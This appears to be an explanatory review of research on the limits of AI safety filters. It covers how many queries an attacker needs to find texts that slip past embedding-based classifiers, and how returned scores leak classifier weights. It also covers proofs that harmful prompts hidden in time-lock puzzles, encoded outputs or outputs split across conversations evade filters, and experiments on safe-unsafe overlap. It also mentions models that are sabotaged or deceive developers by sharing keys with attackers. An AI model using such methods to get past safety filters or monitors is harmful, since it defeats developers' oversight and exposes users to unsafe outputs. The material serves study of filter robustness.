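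Suppose the blocked set is convex and the cost adds up the changes in all $D$ numbers. The points within a given cost of the attacker's ideal form a diamond with $2D$ corners. If the filter blocks every corner, it must also block the whole diamond, so $2D$ queries are enough to test one level of cost. The attacker then halves the range of possible costs $L$ times, which takes at most $2DL$ queries. In a refined version, the number of queries grows as $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$. No method can guarantee success with fewer than $D$ queries.

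Measuring changes to the input by straight-line distance gives a very different result. The points within a given distance form a ball, which has no corners, so showing that the filter blocks the whole ball takes an enormous number of blocked points. Nelson and colleagues proved that finding an allowed point within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the shortest possible distance can require at least $\alpha^{(D-2)/2}$ queries, where $\alpha = (1+\varepsilon)^2 / ((1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1)$. This bound is for the worst case over all convex blocked sets, and it does not protect a linear filter. If the allowed set is convex, the number of queries a randomized search needs grows roughly as $D^5$.

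A typical safety filter probably meets neither condition, because unsafe texts tend to be scattered among valid ones. This leaves gaps between parts of the blocked set and holes in the allowed set. A filter that applies several linear tests and blocks any text that fails at least one does have a convex allowed set. With a small neural network, neither set has to be convex.

An irregular boundary can make the search harder. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, considered an attacker who knows how the developer trained the classifier but hasn't seen the training examples. Each query returns one yes-or-no answer, so $q$ queries can distinguish at most $2^q$ possibilities. If every fixed plan of attack works against only one in a million of the classifiers that the training could have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to choose a plan that works.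 A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example, so its boundary depends on local details everywhere. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, for such a classifier on a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They argue that linear classifiers might be far less secure.

The attacker in that theorem has to do at least half as much damage, over the whole range of inputs, as one who knows the classifier completely. The bound therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who needs only one false negative, which is a much easier task. The lower bounds on finding the smallest change offer little reassurance either, because many attackers would accept a far larger change than necessary as long as the text still worked.

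### What a score gives away

All these counts assume that the attacker sees only "allowed" or "blocked". A filter that also returns its score reveals much more. Many classifiers convert $w \cdot z + b$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot z + b)})$, and anyone can invert this formula to recover $w \cdot z + b$. Each query then gives one equation in $D+1$ unknowns, the $D$ weights and $b$. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) introduced this method, and *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that $D+1$ random inputs are very likely to be enough.

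In the toy example, the original scores of the soup recipe, the clinical account and the overdose instructions were 0.15, 0.8 and 1.35. These scores and the embeddings determine both weights and the constant exactly, but the three verdicts (allowed, blocked, blocked) are consistent with infinitely many lines.

An attacker who sees only the filter's verdicts can still locate a flat boundary, but needs more queries. Finding a number to one part in a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so finding 896 weights should take about 9,000. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) supports this estimate. It presents a method whose query count grows as $D \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the direction of $w$, and proves that this is close to the best possible. Hiding the score of a linear filter therefore multiplies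 the number of queries an attacker needs by about ten. This is worth doing because it affects ordinary users very little, but the attack remains feasible.

The table compares the results for an embedding of 896 numbers, omitting constant and logarithmic factors that the theorems don't specify. The third row assumes that the highest possible cost is 1,000 times the lowest and that the attacker wants to be within 10% of the optimum, so $L = 7$.

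| Filter | Attacker sees | Queries | For 896 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | Score | $D+1$ | 897 |
| Flat boundary | Verdict | About $D\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | About 9,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
| Blocked set convex, cost adds up the changes | Verdict | At most $2DL$ | 12,544 |
| Blocked set convex, straight-line cost | Verdict | At least $\alpha^{(D-2)/2}$ in the worst case | About $10^{56}$ to get within a factor of two |
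| Allowed set convex | Verdict | About $D^5$ | About $6 \times 10^{14}$ |

The last row is polynomial, and theorists would call such a search efficient, but no attacker could send that many queries to a chatbot.

A developer could also reverse some verdicts at random. If the filter reverses 10% of them, independently each time, an attacker can repeat every query five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. So this defence multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by about five. It also blocks 10% of the valid responses the filter would have allowed and lets through 10% of the unsafe ones it would have caught.

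### From vectors to text

Some of the theorems assume the attacker can query any vector, but a real attacker writes text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to find an actual object, such as an email, for each point they want to test, and that this is generally difficult.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares a searcher who can query any point with one who has to choose from a given pool. Imagine 1,000 texts whose embeddings lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear filter might block exactly one text and allow the other 999. Each "allowed" answer rules out one candidate, so finding the blocked text can take almost 1,000 queries. A searcher who can also query points off the circle can repeatedly halve the set of candidates. In two dimensions, the number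 of queries grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with free choice of points and as $1/\varepsilon$ with a pool, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the searcher's estimate gets wrong. Someone writing to a chatbot is probably between the two, since new texts are easy to write but most vectors don't correspond to any text. This limit on which points can be queried weakens Lowd and Meek's guarantees for continuous features, those for both of Nelson and colleagues' searches, and the $D\log(1/\varepsilon)$ result.

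It affects the result about scores much less. The equations can be solved with almost any $D+1$ different embeddings, so ordinary texts are enough if the attacker can compute their embeddings. Hiding the encoder prevents this. Lowd and Meek left open the question of when an attacker could work out unknown features. An attacker who had the exact weights would know where the boundary is, but would still need to find a text on the other side of it.

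The noise calculation has a similar gap, because the vector 0.23 away may not belong to any text. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) describes a controlled experiment with images in which the number of deliberately caused errors fell by 90% when only changes that produced another realistic input were allowed. If the same is roughly true of text, most of the errors near a given embedding are harmless, because nobody can write a text that triggers them. But the errors that remained in the experiment tended to be close to the true boundary between the categories, where people also found the images hard to classify. In a safety filter, the corresponding errors would involve texts in the overlap.

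Lowd and Meek's theorem about words assumes that the attacker can only add or remove whole words, which seems closer to the chatbot case. But it also assumes that each word adds a fixed amount to the score. Modern encoders take context into account, so the theorem's limit of twice the minimum number of changes doesn't apply to filters built on them.

The text must also stay useful to the attacker, and none of the cost measures captures this well. Removing "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning of an instruction, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word and preserve the meaning. This weakens both of Lowd and Meek's guarantees and those of Nelson and colleagues, because a low-cost change may not leave the text useful. Nelson and colleagues' method also can't guarantee a result close to the best one when some features cost nothing to change, because an allowed point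 might be arbitrarily far away along those features.

Usefulness also matters for the noise formula, because the formula assumes that a small change never alters the correct verdict. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a panda with some static added, but it often fails in the overlap, where a text close to an unsafe one can be harmless. The filter would be right to allow the harmless text, which would be of no use to the attacker.

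An output filter checks text written by the AI model, which the attacker can influence only through the prompt. The attacker may also not learn the filter's verdict, since a refusal could come from the model itself, and a filter could replace a response without any notice. Every query count in the table assumes a clear verdict each time. The results on random reversals help only if the errors are independent. If the filter hides all its verdicts on one topic, repeating the query doesn't reveal them.

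Finally, the developer can watch the queries. A search that takes 9,000 queries, many of them close to the boundary, looks quite unlike ordinary use, and developers have begun to test ways of detecting repeated probing. Nelson and colleagues point out that their searches start from the text the attacker wants to get through, which makes the attacker's purpose easier to guess. Their theorems don't account for the risk of being noticed and assume that the filter stays the same throughout. Neither they nor Lowd and Meek determine what happens when the developer retrains it during the search. Monitoring and retraining weaken the conclusions about query counts, but not those about distances, and they work only if the queries go through the developer's servers. People who downloaded Stable Diffusion could query its safety checker as often as they liked without anyone noticing.

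## Proofs that some unsafe outputs escape any filter

Several computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can completely separate unsafe texts from valid ones. If a filter could, an attacker would have no false negatives to find. Most of the proofs cover every program that reads a text and returns a verdict, sometimes within a time limit, so they also apply to filters that use embeddings, however good the encoder.

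### When the filter has less time than the model

Filters usually use much less computing power than the models they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this gap is large enough, an attacker can hide a harmful prompt from the filter.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by some $n$. For example, with $n = 77$, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but only the remainder of 1,024 after dividing by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ matters. That remainder is 4, and $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits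 long and billions of squarings, the maker, who knows the primes, still finishes almost at once. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and adding more computers doesn't help much.

The theorem assumes that the filter can send prompts to the model but can't read its weights, and that it lets through nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones. Ball and colleagues construct a second source, whose prompts hide a harmful request behind a puzzle, and a modified model that solves the puzzle and carries out the request. On innocent prompts, the modified model almost always behaves like the original. They prove that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart much better than chance. A filter that blocks 1% of the innocent prompts therefore blocks barely more than 1% of the harmful ones, and its AUC on these prompts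 is close to 0.5.

This differs from irreducible overlap because the prompt contains the information needed to identify it as harmful. An encoder with enough time could solve the puzzle and separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

"Much faster" is a demanding condition. If the model can take $t$ steps, the theorem covers only filters limited to well under $t^\varepsilon$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, a model capable of a trillion steps could hide prompts from filters limited to well under a million steps. The theorem would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues argue that such a powerful filter makes little sense, since the developer could use it in place of the model and would then have to make the filter itself safe. This argument seems to overlook classifiers that are as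 large as the chatbot but can't replace it because they were trained only to give verdicts.

Ball and colleagues also prove a version in which the filter can have more computing power than the model, as long as it runs in polynomial time. In this version, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that attackers can use to write to it. Because the model has to cooperate, the result applies to models that have been sabotaged or have learned to deceive their developers.

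Even the model in the main theorem has to look for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived. They reply that attackers have exploited flaws that once looked contrived, such as the one used in a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take such constructions seriously, but one example doesn't show how often they lead to real attacks.

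The theorem about prompts does not prove that unsafe outputs can escape an output filter. Once the modified model has solved the puzzle, it answers the hidden request in plain text, which an output filter can read.

### When the harm is hidden in the output

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters. They assume a function that gives the true harm of every output. The model and the filter may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs, but neither has access to the function's value for a new one. The theorem shows that any model whose outputs are varied enough can be modified so that its outputs are harmful under some such function, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs.

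This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, because the proof relies instead on a resource gap between the filter and the harm function, which determines whether an output is harmful. In the proof, an output counts as harmful if it contains a puzzle with a harmful solution, and finding that solution can take far longer than any practical filter could run. Ball and colleagues interpret the harm function as what happens in the world when somebody acts on the output.

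This assumption suits some harms better than others. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The harm might become clear only after the company has followed the plan. By contrast, instructions for an overdose are harmful because a reader can understand and follow them, and a filter with the reader's knowledge and time could understand them too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Filtering is harder when the reader holds a key that the filter lacks, but this again requires a model that writes for that reader.

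The researchers conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. A probe differs from such a filter because it reads activations the model has already computed. In both constructions, the modified model processes the unlocked harmful request at some point, so its activations could contain information that an outside filter doesn't have time to compute. That information would still be hard to find if the model had been built to conceal it.

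### When no algorithm can decide

A filter with unlimited computing time could solve the puzzles, but it still couldn't enforce some policies perfectly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text and a policy that is a fixed set of forbidden texts. They define a filter as any program that always finishes and returns a verdict. They prove that a perfect filter, with no false negatives or false positives, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine in finite time whether any given text is forbidden.

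If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, the developer could correct them with a list of exceptions and get a perfect filter, which undecidability rules out. A filter that never misses a forbidden output therefore blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Randomizing the verdicts doesn't help either, since every randomized filter has some output that it gets wrong at least half the time.

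The clearest undecidable policy forbids programs that would ever do something harmful, such as deleting the user's files. Suppose a filter could always recognise them. Take any program A and write a new one that runs A first and deletes the files if A finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when A finishes, so the filter could be used to determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such filter can exist. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies a more general result, Rice's theorem, to language models. The theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes is allowed, unless the policy allows all programs or none. Since language models write programs, whether an output's meaning makes it permissible is undecidable in general.

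Amer and colleagues work out which policies are decidable, partly from older results.

| What the policy forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain any phrase on a banned list | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that take a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
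| Programs that ever take a harmful action | No |
| Messages that lead a perfectly obedient reader with unlimited time to a harmful action | No |
| Any set of texts, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes |

The sixth row assumes a reader who carries out any program exactly, which no person does. Amer and colleagues say their result is not a theorem about persuasion. The undecidability results therefore apply most directly to code. A policy against dangerous medical advice is more likely to fail because it's vague than because it's undecidable.

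The last row covers all real chatbots, because they all have a maximum output length. A perfect filter for such a chatbot exists in principle, because it could store the verdict for every possible output. But for outputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the list would have about $10^{4699}$ entries. Amer and colleagues also prove that if the unlimited policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce a correct filter for every maximum length. These results don't rule out a good filter for a particular chatbot.

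A monitor can also get around the limit in the fifth row if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. It can then perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions without predicting what the program will do. For a model that runs code, controlling its actions may therefore offer a guarantee that checking the code beforehand can't.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

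A filter can be wrong about infinitely many possible outputs and still rarely make a mistake in practice. Amer and colleagues show this by constructing a filter that stores the correct verdict for each output on a finite list, which covers 99.9% of what the chatbot writes, and blocks everything else. The filter lets no unsafe output through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of what the chatbot writes. Its infinitely many mistakes are all among the outputs that are not on the list. The same construction works for any policy and any target error rate above zero, but someone must supply the correct verdicts, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every list.

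Rare errors still matter if attackers look for them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from attackers, $\sigma$ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and $\lambda$ the least harm that such an output does. The expected harm per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda,$$

however low the filter's average error rate is. If 0.1% of a million uses come from attackers and 1% of those succeed, 10 forbidden outputs get through. At $10,000 of harm each, that is $100,000 in total, or 10 cents per use.

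Amer and colleagues assume these three quantities rather than derive them from their theorem. Proving that a false negative exists doesn't determine $\sigma$, which depends on how many queries the search takes and how closely the developer is watching. It doesn't determine $\lambda$ either, and the texts proven to exist may be of no use to anyone.

### When the harm depends on the reader

A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed set of texts, but Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what the user can decode. If a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy is also forbidden for anyone who can decrypt it. If the user may know any reversible code and the model can write in it, any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the output has no information about which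 code the user has in mind, so to be consistent it has to block everything or nothing.

More computing power doesn't help the filter, because the missing information isn't in the text. But the proof depends heavily on allowing *any* code. For a soup recipe to stand for a particular set of overdose instructions, there must be a codebook that links the two, and a user who has the codebook already has the instructions. A general-purpose cipher avoids this problem, but its output usually looks unlike normal chatbot text, which gives the filter a reason to block it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often don't know which outputs the filter permits, so they can't choose a code to match them. They also note that the theorem doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the response, as many do.

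Another argument applies to any filter that checks each output separately. A harmful program can consist of parts that each have ordinary uses. A user can obtain the parts in separate conversations and assemble them, so the filter never processes the whole program. A better encoder wouldn't prevent this, because the filter classifies each part correctly.

In the most extreme case, the filter permits only two different outputs, but a model that follows instructions well enough could still use them to reveal any text, one bit per conversation. At 8 bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, which limits the practical danger. The user must also know how to combine the parts. Anyone can get the letters of the alphabet from a chatbot, but arranging them into a forbidden text requires knowing the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the practical risk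 has to be assessed case by case.

### Does a floor appear in tests?

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combine a theoretical argument with an experiment. They start from the fact that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. They then consider filters that can query the model at most $q$ times per prompt before selecting an output. They claim that for every $q$, there is a rate of harmful outputs above zero that no such filter can get below, but they give only proof sketches, not full proofs.

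A filter that is free to refuse can reduce the harmful rate to zero by replacing every response with a canned refusal, so the claim can hold only for a filter that has to return something the model wrote. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's responses to some prompt is harmful. If the filter draws $q$ independent responses, all of them are harmful with probability $p^q$, and then even a perfect classifier has to return a harmful one. For $p = 0.3$ this probability is 30% at $q = 1$, 0.8% at $q = 4$ and about four in a billion at $q = 16$. It is never zero, but it soon becomes negligible. One of the paper's lower bounds, for filters that learn only statistical averages, also shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, so neither result implies that the harmful rate will level off above zero.

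It did seem to level off in the experiment. Dutt and colleagues wrote cybersecurity prompts and took unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which was also the source of the responses in Kadadekar's experiment. One filter sampled several responses and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. A second also used length and signs of confidence, and a third used some of its queries to set a threshold for the score. The table gives the share of returned outputs that were harmful.

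| Model | Filter | $q=1$ | $q=16$ | $q=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Keywords | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| | Keywords, length, confidence | 45% | 31% | 29% |
| | Adjusted threshold | 44% | 30% | 27% |
| Nemotron Super (70B) | Keywords | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| | Keywords, length, confidence | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| | Adjusted threshold | 32% | 20% | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | Keywords | 24% | 12% | 9% |
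| | Keywords, length, confidence | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| | Adjusted threshold | 25% | 13% | 10% |

The decline slowed after 16 queries but didn't stop. For the largest model with the keyword filter, the rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries. Since 64 was the most queries tested, the experiment can't show where the rate would have settled. A filter that also looked for exploit patterns and had a self-critique step let some harmful outputs through too.

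The slowdown has simpler explanations than a theoretical limit. A filter that scores a harmful response as safe because of its wording will make the same mistake however many responses it draws. Many of the harmful outputs that survived had such wording, presenting dangerous content in an educational or analytical frame. Keywords also determined which outputs counted as harmful, so some of the remaining "harm" may be labeling error that even a perfect filter couldn't remove. Dutt and colleagues caution that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

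The experiment therefore gives the theorem little support. The theorem covers every possible filter within the query limit, and a positive rate for a handful of keyword-based filters would be unsurprising even if the theorem were false. A few prompts that the model almost always complies with could also produce a plateau. If 99% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, all 64 samples are harmful 53% of the time. A filter that has to return one of the samples must then return a harmful response, whereas an ordinary output filter could block them all.

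## Experiments on how far safe and unsafe responses overlap

Experiments can measure how much the embeddings of safe and unsafe responses overlap in practice, which no theorem determines, but their results differ widely. In one experiment, a filter that missed about 5% of unsafe responses blocked roughly 80% of the safe ones, while in another, a filter that missed about 5% of harmful prompts blocked only about 5% of the harmless ones. Most of this difference comes from the test data, especially whether the safe and unsafe texts were about the same topics.

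### Responses to the same prompts

Kadadekar designed his experiment so that a classifier could not infer a response's label from its topic. From BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers that people labeled as safe or unsafe, he kept only the prompts that had drawn both kinds of answer. From PKU-SafeRLHF, he kept pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. If the prompt asks about poisons, both answers are about poisons, and a classifier has to tell them apart by something other than topic. He also used Aegis 2.0, in which a jury of language models had labeled the responses, but he did not match the prompts there and treated the results as secondary evidence.

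The experiments used four encoders without training them further. Two were small sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet. The other two were the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with last-layer activations averaged over each response. About 70% of the prompts were used for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing, with all responses to a prompt kept in the same split. The test sets had 1,868 responses from BeaverTails, 3,486 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 948 from Aegis.

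His simplest score is the cosine similarity between a response's embedding and the average safe embedding. An earlier detector for models with hidden triggers uses this score, which needs no unsafe examples. Such examples can be scarce or sensitive. A second score subtracts the average unsafe embedding from the average safe one and measures how far along the resulting direction a response lies. For comparison, he also trained an ordinary linear classifier and scored responses by length and by twelve style features, such as punctuation and word length. The table gives the AUC of each method, with the range over the four encoders, treating higher scores as safer.

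| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe response | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe-minus-unsafe direction | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Similarity to the average safe response barely separates safe from unsafe responses on the human-labeled data, and on Aegis it does worse than chance. With MiniLM, when one safe and one unsafe Aegis response were picked at random, the unsafe one was more similar to the average safe response 64% of the time. Style features did better than this similarity measure for every encoder on every collection. The embeddings still contain information about safety, since the safe-minus-unsafe direction and the trained classifier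 both do better than chance in every case.

### Why safe examples alone don't fix a direction

Kadadekar proves that this failure can't be repaired by collecting more safe examples. Scale every embedding to length 1. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average safe and unsafe embeddings, $a$ the length of $\mu_s$, and $e = \mu_s / a$ the direction in which it points. The similarity score of a response $z$ is $z \cdot e$. Its average over safe responses is $a$ and its average over unsafe responses is $\mu_u \cdot e$, so the average gap in the score is

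$$\Delta = a - \mu_u \cdot e.$$

Safe examples determine $a$ and $e$ but give no information about $\mu_u$. Suppose every unsafe embedding is either $e$ or $-e$, with probabilities $(1+b)/2$ and $(1-b)/2$ for some $b$ between 0 and 1. Their average is $be$, so the gap is $a - b$. If $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, safe responses score 0.5 higher on average. If $b = 0.9$ instead, unsafe responses score 0.2 higher on average. The safe responses are identical in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which case is real, however many they collect. The same construction works for any $a$ strictly between 0 and 1.

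Unsafe responses can be more similar to the safe average than safe responses are, because the average of varied safe responses lies between them, in a region that unsafe responses may occupy. For example, two safe responses at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have an average of (0.71, 0). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with that average, while an unsafe response at (1, 0) has a cosine of 1. In Kadadekar's data, the safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.825 and 0.999. The unsafe average was often longer along that direction, which is the condition for a negative gap.

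A developer could reverse the score whenever its AUC is below 0.5, but would need unsafe examples to find that out. Whether the score should be reversed also varies between datasets. With the smaller Qwen model, the AUC was significantly above 0.5 on BeaverTails and significantly below it on Aegis.

Subtracting the unsafe average solves the problem of the sign. The score is then $z \cdot (\mu_s - \mu_u)$, and its average gap is

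$$(\mu_s - \mu_u)\cdot(\mu_s - \mu_u) = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_u \rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. A positive gap between the averages is still compatible with a great deal of overlap, as the AUCs show.

In principle, unlabeled responses can replace the unsafe examples. If a share $\pi$ of them is unsafe, their average is $\mu_m = (1-\pi)\mu_s + \pi\mu_u$, so $\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi(\mu_s - \mu_u)$, which is the right direction shortened by the factor $\pi$. When between 29% and 57% of the unlabeled responses were unsafe, the method recovered part or most of the improvement. At 5%, the difference was so short that differences between the two samples of safe responses outweighed it, and the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56. The same number of *labeled* unsafe responses, from 80 to 634 depending on the collection, gave AUCs of 0.57 to 0.79. Since unsafe outputs probably make up well under 5%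 of a chatbot's traffic, developers who want to use this direction will have to collect and label some.

### How many safe responses the filter blocks

Kadadekar also chose thresholds that let through 5% of the unsafe responses in data reserved for setting them, then applied those thresholds to the test sets. The next table shows the share of safe responses that the safe-minus-unsafe direction accepted. The figures in brackets are the two-curve model's predictions, calculated from each AUC and the share of unsafe responses that actually got through in the test.

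| Encoder | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 8% (8%) | 17% (16%) | 25% (29%) |
| mpnet | 9% (10%) | 15% (17%) | 29% (36%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 7% (8%) | 23% (18%) | 19% (23%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10% (9%) | 26% (22%) | 21% (27%) |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter accepts only 15–26% of safe responses. If 1% of 10,000 responses were unsafe and the same rates applied, it would block about 95 unsafe responses and between 7,300 and 8,400 valid ones. For an AUC of 0.70, in the middle of the range for this collection, the two-curve model predicts that a filter missing exactly 5% of unsafe responses accepts 18% of safe ones. The model's predictions are within five percentage points of the measured acceptance rates for both human-labeled collections. On Aegis, it overestimates the acceptance rate for all four encoders, perhaps because the embeddings of some unsafe responses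 lie deep among those of safe ones.

The trained classifier should do better, although Kadadekar gives only its AUC. Using its best AUC on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.843, the two-curve model predicts that the classifier would block 59% of safe responses at a 5% false negative rate. Using its best AUC on BeaverTails, 0.695, the model predicts 82%. Kadadekar describes these scores as diagnostics rather than filters. He tested only English text and didn't test language models fine-tuned to judge safety, which could separate the same responses better.

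### Five studies with much better results

*Reflex-Guard* reports far less overlap. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and reserved another 4,568 for testing. The classifier had an AUC of 0.984. At a threshold of 0.25, it missed 5.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones.

Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, use the order of the tokens as well as their embeddings. They fit one linear rule that predicts each token's embedding from the one before it in unsafe texts, and another that does the same in safe texts. A new text counts as unsafe if the first rule predicts it sufficiently better than the second. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ with the share $R$ of unsafe texts that the classifier catches:

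$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On 12,000 test responses from BeaverTails, the best F1 was 80%. Including prompts and testing only texts of at least 150 tokens raised it to 87%.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained linear probes on prompt activations from one layer of a model. For each domain, such as finance or social media, they used 500 labeled prompts to train a probe, 100 to choose the layer and the rest to test it. They repeated this with four different splits. F1 was 0.94–0.99 in finance and 0.67–0.83 on social media.

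In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) introduced HERALD, a probe that uses every layer of a language model. It measures how far the activation at the prompt's last token points in a learned "harm" direction at each layer, then classifies the prompt by how this measurement changes across layers. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight sets of prompts, including a held-out part of WildGuardMix. Its average F1 was 85–89%, depending on the language model. It also let through 98.6–98.9% of the prompts in seven benign benchmarks.

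*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes T3, a method that learns only from safe texts, as the failed similarity score did. Its training data was about 40,000 harmless prompts from three collections of instructions for chatbots. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, T3 flagged 2.0% of held-out safe prompts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of Davidson, a hate speech dataset, it flagged 3.5% of them. The best existing method flagged 75.2% and 61.7%, respectively.

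| Study | What the classifier reads | Where the safe and unsafe texts come from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reflex-Guard* | Prompts | Different collections | 5.4% false positives, 5.3% false negatives |
| Akrout and colleagues | Responses, prompts or both | The same collection | F1 of 80% on BeaverTails responses |
| Ermellino and colleagues | Prompts | The same domain | F1 of 0.67–0.99 across policy domains |
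| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Prompts | The same test sets for F1, separate benign benchmarks for false positives | Average F1 of 85–89%; 98.6–98.9% of benign prompts passed |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Mostly prompts and posts | Different collections | 2.0% and 3.5% false positives at 5% false negatives |

Some of these results are less impressive than they look, because F1 can be high despite a lot of overlap when unsafe texts are common. The F1, recall and accuracy that Akrout and colleagues give for BeaverTails imply that about 55% of their test responses were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 71%. The same figures imply that their classifier missed 22% of unsafe responses and flagged 21% of safe ones. Under the two-curve model, reducing the misses to 5% would raise the share of safe responses flagged to about 53%, which is better than Kadadekar's filters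 but still far too high for ordinary use.

HERALD's pass rate is an average over prompts that are easy to recognize as safe. It passed every prompt in sets of school mathematics problems and programming tasks, which rarely resemble dangerous requests. On Alpaca, a set of varied instructions closer to what people ask a chatbot, it flagged 3–6%.

### Do the classifiers recognise harm or topic?

All the harmless prompts in *Reflex-Guard* came from AlpacaEval, a general collection of requests, and all the harmful ones came from other sources. Of the 2,568 harmful test prompts, 800 were variants of a set of questions in Bengali and 968 were prompts users had written to get around chatbots' rules. A classifier could identify many of these by their language or style without detecting harm.

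Kadadekar also trained a logistic regression on 384-dimensional embeddings from a small sentence encoder, so we can use his results to estimate how much the data matter. His AUCs were 0.63, 0.73 and 0.82 on the three collections, compared with 0.984 in *Reflex-Guard*. The encoders were different models, but both were small and of the same general kind, so the difference between the datasets is a more likely explanation for most of the gap.

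*Reflex-Guard* replies in effect that AlpacaEval includes legitimate questions about violence, medicine and law, and that the classifier let most of them through. But if such questions are a small part of the collection, a classifier could block many of them and still have a low average. The paper also reports that the best classifier scored none of 2,000 harmless prompts above 0.03. That can't be right as stated, because the same classifier's precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 implies that it flagged roughly 5% of them.

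The contrast is greater in T3's tests, where OffensEval and Davidson consist of Twitter posts and the safe texts are instructions for a chatbot. A method that only distinguished tweets from instructions would score very well, but it would also flag harmless tweets. Ganguly and colleagues include off-topic queries among the texts T3 should flag. They also report that T3, trained on English alone, performed consistently in more than 14 languages. Since their standard procedure takes the harmful texts from each benchmark and the safe ones from their own collection, flagging all non-English text would also help produce that result.

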